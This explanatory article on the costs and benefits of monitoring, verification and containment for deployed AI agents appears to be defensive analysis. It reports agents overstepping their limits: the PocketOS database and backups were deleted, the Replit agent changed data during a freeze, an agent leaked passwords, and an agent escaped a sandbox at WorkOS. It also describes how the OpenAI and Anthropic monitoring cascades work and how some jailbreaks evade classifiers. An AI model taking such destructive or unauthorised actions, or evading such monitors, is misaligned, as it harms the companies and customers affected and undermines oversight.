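# Cost-benefit analysis of safety overhead for deployed AI agents

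## What is safety overhead, and what is it weighed against?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Companies that use agents guard against the agents' mistakes by buying or building software that monitors them, having people approve their riskier steps, and blocking access to systems they do not need. Safety overhead is everything that someone spends or gives up to make an agent safer. It is weighed against the harm that the agent would otherwise have done. A cost-benefit analysis tries to express both in one unit, usually money, to find out whether a given safeguard is worth having.

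A programmer at a software company might ask a coding agent, in ordinary English, to find out why a test server rejects logins. The agent, a language model connected to the company's computers, reads files, writes code, runs it, looks at the error and tries again. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to decide whether to act on it, but a coding agent has often already acted by the time anyone reads its explanation.

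OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents of this kind, at the prices it charges outside developers. Agents' work has also shifted from looking things up toward changing them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

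### What can go wrong

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database with a single request to the company's cloud provider. The provider's system allowed the same request to delete the backups too. PocketOS was down for 30 hours. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent deleted the data because it misinterpreted a routine task.

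Nine months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Lemkin said that a "code and action freeze" was in force at the time, but the agent could still change the data.

Leaks are harder to notice, since nothing stops working. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, and that no one caught it for two hours.

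An agent can also enter someone else's system. WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, said in November 2026 that an agent had pulled customer records from one of its internal sales tools. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a secondhand report of the company's bulletin. Part of it rests on the word of the researcher who ran the agent, who was testing its hacking skills and says it escaped from an isolated test environment.

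Anecdotes like these show which losses belong in the calculation, but not how often those losses occur. Public information about such incidents is also limited. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold had gathered 59 incidents by the end of October 2026, and fewer than a quarter came with a full account of the cause.

The size of a loss depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a test environment as reversible. But a backup can make a deletion reversible. If PocketOS had kept a copy of its data where the agent's request could not reach it, the company could have recovered from the same nine-second deletion by spending some hours restoring files.

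### Monitoring, verification and containment

Monitoring means using people or software to watch an agent for harmful behaviour and respond to it. OpenAI does this with its own coding agents. After each session, a language model reviews the agent's commands and written reasoning and passes suspicious cases to a person (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Partnership on AI argues for monitoring agents as they work, so that the monitor can halt the agent or call for help.

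A monitor's speed determines which harms it can prevent or limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. An alert that fast could have shortened the two-hour exposure at Meta, but it would have reached PocketOS long after the database was gone.

Verification means checking a proposed action or finished piece of work before it takes effect. In the software company, if the agent proposes a command that deletes a table of customer records, the system could hold the command until a programmer confirms it. This works however fast the agent acts, because the harmful step waits for the check. But the check also delays every harmless step that goes through it, and a tired programmer may still approve a harmful one.

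Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or change. OpenAI, for example, requires stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code and cuts higher-risk jobs off from the internet. Programmers can take the simpler step of not giving an agent the password to the live database, so that it cannot delete the database even if it misreads its task or a hacker tricks it.

Srikumar and Nguyen reject the objection that containment makes monitoring unnecessary. They argue that constraints work only against failures someone predicted, and that monitoring exists for the rest. This seems a little too strong, because cutting a network connection also stops failures nobody predicted. But their argument holds for access the agent needs to do its job, since an agent assigned to repair the live database must be able to change it. It also holds where the isolation itself is flawed, as the WorkOS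 case suggests.

### Four kinds of cost

Safety overhead consists of computing, staff time, delay, and useful work that is blocked or given up. OpenAI incurred all four in the summer of 2026, when it tightened its controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Computing overhead is the easiest kind to state, but it is still easy to get wrong. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than training it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described this as a fifth of a computing cluster. That is an overstatement, because adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of work makes monitoring a sixth of the total. The 20% also applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI's post does not give that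 work's share of the company's total computing. The estimate does not automatically apply to the median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day either, because OpenAI tied it to training and evaluation jobs and said the overhead varies substantially among them.

Staff spend time answering alarms and approving actions. When OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at once. A reviewer may also need expertise in the subject. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, someone has to judge whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory, which a person trained only to sort alerts cannot do. David Menninger of the research firm ISG said in ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* that 90% of AI-enabled work still involves humans. Only part of that involvement is safety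 overhead, because the figure includes people whom the AI is merely assisting.

Safety measures can delay a programmer by minutes while they wait for an approval, or a company's launch by months. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Menninger told ITPro that leaving controls until late in a project can add months to it. To put a money figure on a delay, an analyst has to estimate what the finished work would have earned or saved during that time.

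Blocked or forgone work is the cost most likely to be left out of an analysis, because no invoice records it. An agent without access to the live database cannot fix a fault there overnight. A filter that wrongly stops a good command may lead the programmer to stop using the agent for that task. At OpenAI, a significant number of jobs were still on hold in mid-August, waiting to be moved to more secure systems. An analysis should count each such job only once, as delay if it runs later or as lost work if it never runs.

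The older term "alignment tax" means the extra development time, extra computing or lost performance that comes with building a system that reliably does what people intend. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term goes back to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found this tax negligible for large models steered with a written prompt. The alignment tax arises in making the model, whereas the overhead of monitoring, verification and containment is added to a finished model and recurs for as long as the agent runs.

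### Expected loss and the rates that change it

Suppose the company's agents run 1,000 commands a week, and ten of those commands each do harm that costs $200 to fix. The expected loss per command is the probability of harm (1 in 100) multiplied by its cost ($200), or $2. Over the week, that adds up to $2,000. The $2 is an average over 990 harmless commands and ten that cost $200 each.

Now the company adds a safeguard, which stops eight of the ten harmful commands each week. Its catch rate, the share of harmful actions it stops, is 80%, and its miss rate, the share it lets through, is 20%. The two commands that still get through cost $400 a week. This remaining expected loss is the residual risk, and safeguards rarely eliminate it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and evidence on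 how well they work in real use is limited.

The catch rate counts only the actions a monitor stops. If a monitor detects a deletion only after it has happened, it hasn't stopped it, so a supplier's detection rate is not the same as a catch rate.

The safeguard also flags some harmless commands. Suppose it flags 99 of the 990. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags or blocks, is then 10%. The reviewer receives 107 flags that week, of which eight are real, so more than nine in ten are false alarms. Because harmless commands far outnumber harmful ones, even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

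Harms differ in size, so a catch rate that counts them all equally can greatly overstate how much of the expected loss a safeguard prevents. Suppose that in every thousand commands, ten cause $200 of harm each and one deletes a database, at a cost of $5,000. The deletion raises the expected loss per command from $2 to $7. A safeguard that stops eight of the small harms but misses the deletion has a catch rate of 73% (eight of eleven), but it prevents only $1,600 of the $7,000 loss, or 23%.

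### Baseline and point of view

A cost-benefit analysis compares the situation with a safeguard to a baseline without it, and subtracts the added cost from the loss prevented. The baseline may be no safeguard at all or whatever the company already uses, and the choice of baseline can reverse the answer.

In the earlier example of ten harmful commands at $200 each, leaving aside the database, the new safeguard prevents $1,600 of loss a week. If it costs $700 a week to run, the company is $900 a week better off than with no protection. But if the company already has an older filter that costs $100 a week and stops six of the ten commands, replacing it with the new safeguard would prevent two more harms, worth $400, for an extra $600. The company should then keep the older filter. Both calculations are correct, but reporting only the $900 would mislead a company that already had the filter.

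Real figures often lack this information. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs before it expanded the system in 2026. The 20% is an estimate for its current monitoring, and the company did not publish the overhead of the earlier system. Someone starting with no monitoring could use the 20% as it is, but judging whether the expansion was worth it would require the difference between the old and new overhead.

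The analysis also needs to specify whose costs and benefits it counts, because the same safeguard has different ones for the developer that makes the model, the company that uses the agent, and society. The 30-hour outage hit PocketOS and the car rental firms that depend on its software, but only some of those firms' losses would appear in PocketOS's accounts. WorkOS and its customers had no say in how a researcher isolated a test agent, but the failure affected them. If a developer charges its customers for monitoring, the charge is an expense for the customers and income for the developer, while the cost to society is only the computing and labour used.

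## What is the basic calculation?

An analyst decides whether a safeguard is worth having by subtracting its cost per action from the loss it prevents per action, then multiplying by the number of actions. The software company's safeguard costs $700 a week for 1,000 commands. Suppose that $200 pays for computing, at 20 cents per command. The other $500 pays for programmers' time, because the safeguard flags about 100 harmless commands a week and each takes $5 of a programmer's time to clear.

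| Symbol | Meaning | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of actions | 1,000 a week |
| *p* | Probability that an action does harm | 1% |
| *L* | Average loss from a harmful action | $200 |
| *d* | Share of the expected loss that the safeguard prevents | 80% |
| *c* | Cost of checking one action | $0.20 |
| *f* | False alarm rate | 10% |
| *k* | Cost of one false alarm | $5 |

The expected loss per command (*pL*) is $2 and the safeguard prevents 80% of it, so *pLd* is $1.60. The check costs 20 cents on every command, harmful or not. About one command in ten sets off a false alarm that costs $5, which averages out at 50 cents per command (*fk*). That leaves a benefit of 90 cents per command, or $900 over the week:

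net benefit = *N*(*pLd* − *c* − *fk*)

This calculation is slightly simplified. The exact number of false alarms is 99, and the programmers also spend time on the eight real alarms, which would add $40 at $5 each. Neither changes the answer here. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, also treat correct responses as free in their main analysis of software that detects intruders on a network. Set-up costs can matter more. If the company had to pay $45,000 to install the safeguard, it would need 50 weeks at $900 a week to earn that back.

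Safety checks can cost more than they save. *StopLoss* (2026) tests monitors that halt an agent's run when it looks likely to fail, to save computing. Such a monitor is worth using only if the computing it saves exceeds its own cost plus the value of the successful runs it wrongly stops. In one test, 425 complete runs cost $28.44, while checking them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20. Checking with the paper's own small monitor cost $0.44. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 avoided 16% of the running cost but spent 44.9% of the original budget on monitoring, so each solved task cost 34.7% more.

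### Break-even harm

The net benefit is zero when the expected loss per action equals (*c* + *fk*)/*d*. This is the break-even harm, and a safeguard is worth its cost only on actions whose expected loss is higher. For the software company, it is $0.70 divided by 0.8, or about 88 cents. The company therefore only needs to know whether its expected loss is above 88 cents per command, which at $200 per harm means more than one harmful command in about 230.

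The company can also apply the threshold to each type of command separately. Suppose that 800 of the weekly commands only read files and have an expected loss of 5 cents each, while the other 200 change something and have one of $9.80 each. The total expected loss is still $2,000. If the safeguard performs equally well on both types, checking only the 200 riskier commands costs $140 and prevents $1,568 in losses, for a net benefit of $1,428, compared with $900 for checking every command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes elaborate review of low-stakes actions as spending in the wrong place.

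The cost of false alarms is easy to leave out, and it can dominate the threshold at which a check becomes worthwhile. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, such as returns and exchanges. A language model then read the end of each conversation and decided whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, for less than one cent per task. The paper's formula for net value adds the value of extra successes to the loss avoided and subtracts the computing cost, but it leaves out the cost of rejecting correct results. Under that formula, a checker that costs one cent per task would be worthwhile once accepting a wrong result costs about 3 cents. If staff had to spend $5 sorting out each wrongly rejected result, the threshold would be about $1.

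There can also be an upper limit on the harm for which a check is worth buying, because a company can refuse to run a command at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out this limit for agents that act on stored information that may be false. Suppose that skipping a command costs the software company $20 in lost work, and that a command that passes the check still has a 0.2% chance of doing harm. If the harm would cost more than $10,000, the expected loss from running the command exceeds $20 even after it passes, so the company should skip the command without buying the check. A more expensive check is worth buying for a narrower range of harms.

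Ulvila and Gaffney found that one intrusion detector is useful only within a range of intrusion rates, assuming that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. If fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions are intrusions, the operator should ignore every alarm. If more than about 7 in 1,000 are, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

### Weighting harms by their size

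Because harms differ in size, *d* must measure the share of dollar losses prevented, not the share of harmful actions stopped. The difference can change whether a safeguard is worth using. Suppose the software company still loses $2,000 a week, but nine of the ten harmful commands cost $20 each and the tenth costs $1,820. A safeguard that stops only the nine prevents $180 of loss, so *d* is 9%. If the safeguard costs $700 a week, using it leaves the company $520 a week worse off, and the break-even harm rises from 88 cents to $7.78 per command.

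An alert that cuts a data leak short also counts towards *d*, although it doesn't raise the catch rate. A check that comes too late may add little to *d* even if it catches the error. Zhang and colleagues note that their checker runs after the agent has finished, so refunds and cancellations may stand even when it rejects the result. The checker rejects 61% of wrong results, but *d* could be considerably lower.

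### Adding a second safeguard

A second safeguard is worth only the losses it prevents that the first one doesn't. Suppose the software company keeps its older filter, which stops six of the ten $200 harms each week, and adds the new safeguard, which stops eight on its own. If those eight include all six that the filter stops, the new safeguard prevents only two more, worth $400 a week. If they include all four that the filter misses, it prevents $800 in weekly losses. The new safeguard costs $700 a week, so the two catch rates (60% and 80%) aren't enough to decide whether to buy it.

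Analysts often fill this gap by assuming that the two safeguards fail independently. The combined miss rate is then 40% times 20%, or 8%, which gives a combined catch rate of 92%. The new safeguard would then stop an average of 3.2 of the remaining four harms, worth $640, and the company should not add it. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, multiplies the miss rates of computer protections in this way and states the assumption openly. Ulvila and Gaffney also assume independence when they combine two intrusion detectors. The assumption is risky for AI agents because two language models that read the same log may well overlook the same thing, and someone who hides an instruction from one may also hide it from the other.

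With *d*₁ as the share of loss that the first safeguard prevents, and *d*₂ as the share of the *remaining* loss that the second prevents, the net benefit of adding the second is:

*N*(*pL*(1 − *d*₁)*d*₂ − *c*₂ − *f*₂*k*)

The costs *c*₂ and *f*₂*k* include only what the second safeguard adds, so a false alarm on a command that the first has already flagged may cost nothing extra. To find *d*₂, the company has to run both safeguards on the same harmful actions and check which of the first one's misses the second catches. Even without that test, the company knows that no addition to the older filter can be worth more than $800 a week, because that is the weekly loss the filter leaves.

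Zhang and colleagues compared their checker alone with a full system that included the checker and also gave the agent a prewritten plan. The checker alone reduced the share of tasks that ended in an accepted wrong result by 48.4 percentage points. The full system reduced it by 49.8 points but added twelve times as much cost. Adding the rest of the system to the checker therefore reduces the share by another 1.4 points, for eleven times the checker's cost. The plans may still be worth their cost because they help agents complete more tasks, which is a separate benefit.

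### When to stop spending

Most safeguards come in more than one strength. A company can check more of its agents' actions, pay for a better monitoring model, or give its reviewers more time. It should increase its spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) restates this marginal rule for managers who budget in millions, who can ask whether another $1 million would reduce the expected loss by more than $1 million.

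The rule works because protection usually has diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who check AI output. It assumes that early checks find the obvious mistakes, while deeper ones require the worker to redo the calculation or consult an expert. Each further check then takes more work and finds fewer errors.

The same reasoning applies to a detector's sensitivity. One detector that Ulvila and Gaffney analyse can catch 60% of intrusions with 2 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions, or 72% with 15. Their intrusion rate, about 65 per million sessions, comes from a simulation of an Air Force base's network. At that rate, the more sensitive setting catches about eight more intrusions per million sessions and sets off about 130 more false alarms. If a missed intrusion costs as much as 500 false alarms, the extra catches are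 worth about 3,900 false alarms, so the operator should choose the more sensitive setting.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the marginal rule its best-known mathematical form. They consider a firm that protects a set of information, such as a customer list. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. *L* is the potential loss, which in their notation already includes the probability that someone attacks. If the firm spends *z*, the probability of a successful attack falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm chooses *z* to maximise:

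[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The net benefit of security spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, that spending nothing leaves the probability of a breach, *v*, unchanged, and that each extra dollar lowers that probability by less than the one before. Enough spending can bring the probability of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes, but not to zero. They also assume that the firm cares only about average outcomes, and they exclude catastrophic losses because they consider this assumption unrealistic for them.

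Suppose an attack is certain, the probability *v* that it causes a breach is 0.5, and a breach would cost $1 million. The expected loss is then $500,000. Suppose also that spending *z* dollars lowers the breach probability to *v*/(1 + *z*/100,000), so the first $100,000 halves it.

| Spending | Breach probability | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
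| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5.00 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $333,000 | $383,000 | $2.22 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $250,000 | $350,000 | $1.25 |
| $124,000 | 22% | $223,000 | $347,000 | $1.00 |
| $200,000 | 17% | $167,000 | $367,000 | $0.56 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $0.20 |

The firm does best by spending about $124,000. If it spends $200,000, the last $76,000 prevents only about $57,000 of loss. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would still approve the larger budget, because it leaves the firm $133,000 better off than spending nothing. Spending $400,000 reduces the risk of a breach to 10%, but leaves the firm no better or worse off than if it had spent nothing.

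Greater vulnerability does not always justify more spending. For one type of curve that Gordon and Loeb study, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is too little to gain, and above it each dollar reduces the risk too little. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives a less extreme example, about an invented appliance manufacturer. For a database whose loss would cost $100 million, the best investment is $4 million if the chance of a breach is 60% but only $3 million if it is 80%, because the paper assumes that spending reduces the risk faster for the more vulnerable database.

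### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two families of breach functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e* of its expected loss, or about 37%. The families are *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α > 0 and β ≥ 1 measure how productive the spending is. In the worked case, this limit is about $184,000, well above the best spending of $124,000. Because β is 1 in that case, the best spending can never exceed 25% of the expected loss, or $125,000.

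Lelarge extended the ceiling to every breach function that is "log-convex" in spending, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In his proof, *x* is the best amount to spend and *R* is the expected loss that remains. At that point the next dollar removes one dollar of *R*, a fraction 1/*R*, and every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. The original expected loss was therefore at least *R* times *e*^(*x*/*R*). As a share of that loss, *x* is at most (*x*/*R*)*e*^(−*x*/*R*), which never exceeds 1/*e*.

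*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the ceiling to AI agents. It recommends that an organisation spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling its agents' actions, and calls anything above that over-insuring. This recommendation is too strong, because the ceiling depends on the shape of the curve, and the curve for some agent safeguards probably has a different shape.

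Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every function that met their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He constructed functions that meet all the assumptions but have optimal spending arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the figure approached 100%. He credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though Hausken had changed the model more, for instance by allowing returns that do not diminish from the start.

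Willemson's examples start from threats that a limited sum can remove entirely. Suppose that every dollar removed nearly the same amount of risk until, at $450,000, none was left. Each dollar would prevent about $1.11 of the $500,000 expected loss, so the company should spend almost the whole $450,000, or 90% of the expected loss. Containment can be similar, since taking away an agent's access to the live database removes a threat in a single step. That step may have a large fixed cost, but Gordon and Loeb state that their result depends on there being no new fixed costs. If moving the agents to an isolated system cost $300,000 and removed the whole $500,000 expected loss, the company would gain $200,000 by spending 60% of its expected loss.

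The ceiling also assumes that attackers do not react. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and gains, and finds that the defender's best spending can reach the full potential loss. An agent's own mistakes are not a reaction to the company's budget, so this objection matters mainly where outsiders try to hijack the agent. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the original model's single period with attacks that arrive in bursts.

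There is little evidence about which curve is realistic. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discusses a study of email viruses that favoured the second of Gordon and Loeb's families but compared it only with the first. He concludes that researchers need more data before they can recommend any particular function. A company could estimate a rough curve by running a safeguard at several levels of effort on the same test actions and adding up the losses it fails to prevent at each level.

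## How much does monitoring cost?

The software company in the worked example pays 20 cents to check each command, whether it lists a folder or deletes a table. Large AI developers avoid a flat rate by using a cascade, which runs a cheap check on most activity and an expensive one mainly on what the cheap check flags. The cost of monitoring then depends mostly on how much activity reaches the expensive stages and how many alerts people have to answer.

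### OpenAI's system, stage by stage

OpenAI announced its expanded monitoring in August 2026 and described it more fully on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The stage that needs the least computation uses activation probes. A language model computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether they resemble those that accompany bad behaviour. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

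Flagged activity goes to a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this model also flags the activity, an investigative agent takes over. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it can read the monitored agent's earlier transcripts, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before anyone receives an alert.

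In the last stage, staff review the alert. OpenAI's August post allows them 30 minutes to establish that it is false, on top of the 30-minute target for issuing it. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By October, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes of the initial automated alert.

OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% computing overhead dates from August and applies to what the system covered then. At that time, it covered all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, as well as all other tool use by the stronger Astra model. By the end of October, the system also covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety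 monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

NDTV Profit's account of the October description contains no newer estimate of how much compute monitoring uses. Even if the rate stayed at 20%, the wider scope would increase the total. Monitoring at that rate adds 2% to a company's total inference if it covers a tenth of the work, and 10% if it covers half. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

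Monitoring only some of an agent's work costs less, but it can miss the work that goes wrong. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

The October description also suggests one reason why the overhead varies so much between workloads. Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning on the most advanced models skip the probes, which are the cheapest stage, and go straight to the language-model reviewer. OpenAI therefore pays for a language model to read all of that work. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to skip the probes to their sensitivity.

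### What a cascade costs

Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *q* the share of actions that the cheap check escalates. Every action incurs the first cost and only the escalated ones incur the second:

cost per action = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

Suppose the software company puts a 1-cent detector in front of its 20-cent check, and the detector escalates 10% of commands. The average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3 cents, so the weekly computing bill for 1,000 commands falls from $200 to $30. If the detector escalated half of all commands, the bill would be $110. If it escalated more than 95%, the cascade would cost more than running the full check on every command.

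A third stage adds its own cost multiplied by both escalation rates. If one escalated command in 20 went on to a $2 automated investigation, five commands a week would reach that stage. They would add $10 to the weekly bill, or 1 cent per command monitored.

The cascade stops fewer harmful commands, because the full check no longer runs on those the detector misses. Suppose the detector flags nine of the week's ten harmful commands and the full check still stops 80% of the ones it examines. The cascade then stops an average of 7.2 harmful commands instead of eight. The company saves $170 on computing but loses $160 more to harm, so on those two items alone it gains only $10 from the cascade.

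In this example, the larger saving comes from having fewer false alarms. The detector escalates 91 harmless commands, and if the full check wrongly flags 10% of them, programmers get about nine false alarms a week instead of 99. At $5 each, that saves about $450, and the company's net benefit rises from about $900 a week to $1,365. The saving shrinks if the same features of a command trigger both the detector and the full check. In the worst case, the full check flags all 91, and the net benefit is $955.

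The detector should usually err towards flagging too much. A needless escalation costs the company 20 cents and a small chance of a false alarm, whereas a missed harm costs $200. If the company made the detector sensitive enough to escalate 20% of commands, and these now included the tenth harmful one, the company would prevent another $160 of loss and pay $20 more for computing and about $50 more for false alarms.

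OpenAI sets its probes this way and also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. For the software company, the same policy would add 45 commands a week to check and raise the cost per command from 3 cents to 3.9. The sample is meant to reveal what the detector misses, but this takes a long time at a small company. If one harmful command slipped past the detector every week, a 5% sample would include one of them about every 20 weeks. At the same rate, a company with a thousand times the traffic would have about 50 in its sample each week.

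### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic has published the clearest before-and-after figures for the cost of a cascade. Its classifiers protect a chatbot against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They screen for attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

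Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a system with one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. The system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and used 23.7% more computing than the same model without protection. An earlier prototype needed too much computing and refused too many harmless questions.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first made the system more expensive. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request across computer code, or to have the model answer in code words that looked innocent on their own. An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt, makes these attacks harder but costs about 50% more than the earlier pair of classifiers. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to it, compared with 13 in 695,000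 queries to the earlier system. That is about half the rate, but the evidence is thin because even at the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up only about four.

The team then put a smaller classifier, which costs about a third as much, in front of a newer exchange classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the exchange classifier costs 1 unit, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report. Because the small classifier runs on all traffic, the cascade can save at most two thirds of the cost of running the exchange classifier alone, however little it escalates.

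The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage classifier alone had already cut the cost threefold, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3. The gap may come from the rounded inputs or from escalated conversations being longer than average.

The largest saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe on the model's activations, similar to OpenAI's first stage. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The new system costs about one-eighth as much as the previous one and less than one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Making the first stage free would have reduced the total cost only 4.3-fold, so the second stage must also have become cheaper or received less traffic.

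The 40-fold saving is relative to the more expensive exchange classifier, whose overhead was 50% higher than 23.7%, or about 36%. A fortieth of that is 0.9%, not the 0.6% that a 23.7% baseline would give. Srikumar and Nguyen also put the new overhead at about 1%. They credit the cascade for the whole saving, but newer models and probes contributed more. The 0.9% is approximate because the systems guarded different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of an expensive model than to that of a cheap one.

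False alarms also fell. In a "shadow" test, where the classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything, the new system flagged 0.05% of it. Some of those flags may be real attempts, so the false alarm rate could be slightly lower. Anthropic's 2025 figure was a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it was not statistically significant. If both figures are accurate, a million conversations would produce about 500 extra refusals instead of 3,800.

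| Figure | What it is a share of | What the system looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI) | Computing for the inference under monitoring | Misconduct by agents in research and testing |
| 23.7% (Anthropic) | Computing for the same model without classifiers | Requests for weapons information |
| About 0.9% (calculated from Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic) | Computing for a model without classifiers | Requests for weapons information |
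| 0.05% (Cunningham and colleagues) | Production traffic | Requests for weapons information |

The factor of 20 in the table compares systems that do different jobs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI overpays. Anthropic's classifiers look for one narrow kind of content in an exchange between a user and a model. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which may only become apparent over hours of tool use. OpenAI also uses automated investigators that reread transcripts and run code. Anthropic's experience makes it plausible that agent monitoring will become cheaper, but probes can't replace these investigations.

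Monitoring can make the agent itself more expensive to run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's written reasoning works substantially better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model then uses more computing to do the same work. A company that chose it because it is easier to monitor should count the cost of the extra computing as safety overhead, although its accounts would show it as an ordinary cost of running the agent.

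### Storing the logs

A monitor that investigates past behaviour needs a record of it. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically log every model call, reasoning step and tool use because of the cost of storing and processing so much data, but they don't estimate that cost.

Storing logs may be the smaller part of the cost of monitoring. Suppose each command leaves 100 kilobytes of log, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. An organisation that runs a million commands a day would collect 36,500 gigabytes in a year, which would then cost $730 a month to store. Having a language model read each day's logs once would cost $1,000 a day, even at a tenth of a cent per command. Pulling the records together is a separate expense, because they are spread among companies that do not share them, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out.

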